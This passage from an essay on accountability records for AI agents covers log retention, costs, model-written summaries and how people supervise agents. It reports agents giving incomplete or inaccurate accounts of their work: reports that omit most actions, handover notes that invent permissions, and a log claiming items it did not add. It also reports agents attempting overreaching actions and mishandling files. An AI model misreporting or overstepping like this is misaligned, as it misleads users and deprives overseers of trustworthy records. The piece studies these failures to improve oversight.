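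An inclusion proof protects the accuracy of the entry the lender sees, but an accurate entry can still mislead if the lender doesn't see later ones. For example, a later entry might record that the insurer had reinstated the policy. The operator should have to include any later entry about the same policy, though the lender would still depend on the operator to find it.

### Whether an operator should log everything

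Shi and DiFranzo argue against logging as much as possible, and would instead judge a record by whether the body that decides a dispute can use it. The user may not understand an exhaustive record, an affected person may be unable to get it, and it may not be connected to anyone who can order a remedy. Such a record may also contain far more about users and employees than a dispute requires. The paper cites research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works and intensify surveillance. Of the 63 documents on agents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, but only nine clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance.

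This is right about the purpose of a log, but someone, usually the operator, has to decide in advance which records will be needed in a future dispute. A missing record also usually helps the operator, because the person making the claim has to prove what happened.

In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the news organisations allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and that it compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". As a result, they argue, the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web. They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown substantial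 copying.

These are one side's allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is heavily redacted. OpenAI called them "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* (Crane-Newman). In August it denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). No ruling had been reported by mid-November. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the two sides have spent years arguing about what the missing conversations contained, and a ruling would not recover them.

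A law that fixes the minimum record would answer Shi and DiFranzo's worry better, because the operator would have discretion only over the rest. Their suggestion that operators preserve more once a dispute begins also needs a faster trigger than a court order. More than sixteen months passed between the Times' complaint and Wang's preservation order. An agent's software could instead give each user a button that stops the deletion of one task's log. If the woman pressed it on Friday, the company would have to keep Tuesday's full record, including the text it had redacted from her copy, but could go on deleting other users' records on schedule.

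## Cost, and whether users can use what they get

If the woman stops the deletion of Tuesday's record, the company has to store it, and she still has to make sense of it. The total burden of an account includes what the provider spends to produce it, the delay, and the reader's time. Any fee the user pays covers part of the provider's spending, so it should not be counted again.

The sum should include any cost of waiting for the account. Suppose a home has a 5% chance of an insurance claim each year, and the average claim is $15,000. Each uninsured day then costs the owner about $2 on average. If she learned of the cancellation only from an account that took 30 days to arrive, the wait would cost her about $60.

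### What a week of agent activity would cost

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. The estimate below covers a busy week in which a personal agent completes ten tasks of that size. It assumes the following:

- A token is about three quarters of a word and takes up four bytes.
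- Storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, and the company keeps the log for 13 months.
- A model costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes, and it summarises each task in 500 tokens.
- A person reads 240 words a minute.
- An engineer costs $100 an hour.

The prices are round numbers, not quotations. If a model costs five times as much, so does its summary.

| Cost | When it arises | Amount |
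|---|---|---|
| Storing the week's log | Every run | 0.1 to 9 cents |
| Listing payments, cancellations, deletions and messages | Every run | Almost nothing |
| Model-written summaries of all ten tasks | On request | $2.05 |
| Reading the summaries | On request | 16 minutes |
| Reading the whole log | On request | 52 hours |
| Replaying one model call 200 times | In a dispute | $9 |
| Two days of an engineer's time | In a dispute | $1,600 |

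Plain text saved once takes the least storage, 4 megabytes for the week. But an agent usually sends the model the whole text so far at every step, so if a task takes 50 model calls and the log saves each one separately, it repeats the text about 25 times. Adding 50 screenshots per task, at half a megabyte each, brings the week to 350 megabytes, which costs only 9 cents to keep. Recording also hardly slows the agent, since Zhang's kernel needed about a millisecond per action.

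The log of one task has about 75,000 words, which take over five hours to read. If the woman's time is worth $20 an hour, reading all ten logs would cost her more than $1,000, about 500 times the price of the summaries. The real cost would be higher, because the logs contain code and web addresses, which people read more slowly than prose.

The last two rows are for a replay of entry 3, with 100 runs for each wording of the insurer's email and 20,000 input tokens per run. The engineer's time costs far more than the computation. Large incidents can require much more computation. METR's $400,000 of credits is about $300 for each of its roughly 1,300 transcripts.

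### Who should pay

The company should pay for the work done on every run and recover the few cents it costs through its ordinary price. The cost of work done on request varies enormously, which supports the draft right's separate terms for basic accounts and deep investigations.

| | Basic account | Deep investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Status, list of actions, linked summary | Replays or an examination of the model's internal state |
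| Provider's cost | About 20 cents per task | $1,600 or more |
| Delay | Minutes at most | Up to 30 days |
| Fee | None | None after a significant loss, otherwise the provider's costs |

A fee for the basic account would recover very little and deter the people who most need one. On Friday the woman doesn't know that her insurance is gone, so even a $5 charge might put her off asking. If somebody keeps asking for the same summary, the company can send the saved copy. In the EU, the first copy of her personal data is already free.

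Charging for deep investigations is easier to defend, but the company that sets the fee may also have caused the problem under investigation. It should therefore quote the fee in advance and refund it if the investigation finds that the agent departed from its instructions.

For a small loss, neither side should want an investigation. If the agent wrongly cancelled a $12 magazine subscription, the company should just refund the money. But if a thousand customers report the same mistake, one investigation costs about $1.60 per complaint, and the company should do it. Making the company pay after a significant loss also gives it a reason to make replays cheaper, for instance by building simulated tools before anyone complains.

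### Summaries written by a second model

A second model can reduce five hours of reading to about two minutes. The agent's own closing message takes even less time to read, but it leaves out a lot. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding-agent sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, and a model that saw only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

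A report can reasonably leave out most actions, since few users want to hear about every file the agent opened. But the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction. Only 0.3% of the actions, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, so listing them all would barely lengthen the reports.

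The number of errors a separate model adds depends on how the company uses it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured mistakes in three systems that research a question and write a report. When a model condensed one document at a time, the mistake rate ranged from 0.9% to 14.9% across the systems. When a model in one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, summarised all the documents from a search together, the rate was 62%. These were documents rather than logs, but the gap is large enough to suggest summarising the log of each task separately.

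The same study attributes the difference between 0.9% and 14.9% mainly to the choice of model. At the prices assumed above, a cheaper model could save the company at most two dollars a week per heavy user, which isn't worth it if that model makes many times more mistakes.

Checking claims is also hard for a small model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the log supported claims in the agents' reports, and compared 99 of its verdicts with a human's. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of verdict, so these numbers don't give an overall error rate. Yang and colleagues' checker, built on GPT-6 Astra, did much better.

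Some mistakes matter more than their frequency suggests. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the notes that agents write to hand over unfinished work. At least 0.1% of one small model's notes and at least 1.3% of another's included a permission that nobody had given. In one part of the study, most of these notes either treated approval to delete one record as covering others or described a pending request as approved. If a summary given to the woman wrongly recorded that she had approved the cancellations, that error could decide her dispute with the company.

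Because of errors like these, the draft right links each statement to a log entry, so she can check a surprising sentence in seconds instead of searching 75,000 words. The link should lead to what the tool returned, not to the agent's description of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

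Ordinary software should generate the list of payments, cancellations, deletions and messages directly from the log, because links can't show what a summary has left out. The model should only add explanations to this list, though it can also help find contradictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it.

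Developers who grade accounts written for users should also require them to pass on accuracy before giving any credit for clarity. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system of models that writes reports on agents' logs, and scores those reports out of 100, with equal weight on five qualities. Only one of the five is whether the report identifies the agent's errors correctly and with support from the log, so a report could in principle fail that part completely and still score 80.

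### A robot with its decisions on display

A correct account is useless if people misunderstand it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested how much people understood about a small tracked robot that searched a pen for humans. Its plan had six drives, or goals, including roaming, avoiding obstacles and sleeping to save its battery. About half the viewers saw only the robot, while the others also saw the ABOD3 display, which showed its active drives.

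In the first experiment people watched a video of the robot, and in the second they watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol. They then explained in their own words what it was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in marked the answers from the video experiment. Both experiments used a score from 0 to 6.

| Experiment | Robot only | Robot and display |
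|---|---|---|
| Video (45 people) | 1.86 (22 people) | 3.39 (23 people) |
| In person (55 people) | 1.89 (28 people) | 3.52 (27 people) |

The display clearly helped. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an earlier report of the video experiment, gives the size of the effect as 0.53 standard deviations. The published scores imply about 0.86, so the display seems to have helped more than that paper reports.

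However, 3.52 out of 6 is only 59%. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports that none of his experiments achieved higher accuracy, including some with larger online samples. Some people with science or engineering degrees saw the display and still had strange theories about the robot. One thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Another wondered whether it was mapping the area and might then throw something into a bucket.

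The display also made people more confident that they understood the robot. At the science centre, the share who said they understood what it was trying to do rose from 50% to 89%. On video, that share hardly changed, so this effect may depend on the setting.

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its decisions aloud instead of displaying them, and found a comparable improvement in understanding. But Wortham reports in his thesis that a talking robot made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood its behaviour. He suggested that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. This robot's speech was at least based on the plan that controlled it, whereas a language-model agent can talk much more fluently about reasons it may never have had, so the same effect could do more harm.

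### How people supervise AI agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 130 often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Those who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, so the most independent agents may get the least scrutiny. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed the work only after the agent had finished, and interviewees questioned the reliability of agents' own summaries.

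This is partly a reasonable response to bad prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever code the file contains.

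Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent attempted some actions that went beyond its task. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. Participants who wrote their own rules, and were asked only when the rules required it, approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules blocked some actions automatically, but the agent still carried out 60% of the overreaching actions it attempted in that group.

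Close attention doesn't reliably reveal errors either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the six solutions contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants had been told that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

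Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents didn't. People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed one. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

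Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied whether presenting the log better would help. They ran three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants and the agent tried to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only half of the participants noticed.

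The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a cited text linked its answer to evidence, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. But several participants who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had looked reasonable, an impression that flowcharts are especially good at creating.

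For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log, linked the two and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log.

| Result | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

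The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. The new interface saved time, but it also made people more confident when they missed a mistake. That increase in confidence was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, although the small sample makes its exact size uncertain. The researchers suspect that the interface's green ticks contributed to it, because a requirement was ticked whenever the agent's log listed it as met.

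Other results are more encouraging. Yan and colleagues found that a visual map of an agent's steps helped people understand its work and diagnose errors better than conventional logs did. The robot display also clearly helped, but the viewers without it had no explanation at all, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin's participants always had the full log. Most people in the studies of software agents were programmers or worked in technology, so the woman would probably find it harder than they did to spot an error in a log.

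### An account that people can use

An account should answer the question first, then give anything urgent or irreversible before the remaining details. Chronological order would put the woman's insurance last, after two streaming services and a magazine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly advises software companies to highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent accessed, and to show in permission requests whether the user can undo the action.

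The account should also mark which statements come from the record and which somebody has inferred, and it shouldn't put a green tick next to both. Assumptions should have their own place, since participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies valued them and sometimes used them to find errors. Anything the agent looked for and couldn't find should also have its own place. Users should be able to get more detail by following links to individual entries.

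On Friday, the woman could receive this:

| Account | Basis |
|---|---|
| Your home insurance ended at midnight on Tuesday. Ring the insurer to restore it. | Recorded: entry 7 |
| The agent also cancelled two streaming services and a magazine. | Recorded: entries 4 to 6 |
| Nobody approved the cancellations individually. | Recorded: entries 4 to 7 |
| The agent probably counted the insurance as a subscription. | Inferred from entry 3 |
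| The words "monthly plan" in an email may have caused this. | Untested; a replay could test it |

She could read it in about 20 seconds and ring the insurer before opening any log entries. She would also know from the last line what a deep investigation would involve.

Before using such a format, a company should test it with ordinary customers. It could include a harmful cancellation in some of the accounts, count how many readers notice, and ask those who don't how confident they are that nothing is wrong. Asking customers whether they like the format would be a poor substitute, because Grunde-McLaughlin's participants appreciated the new interface even though it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.
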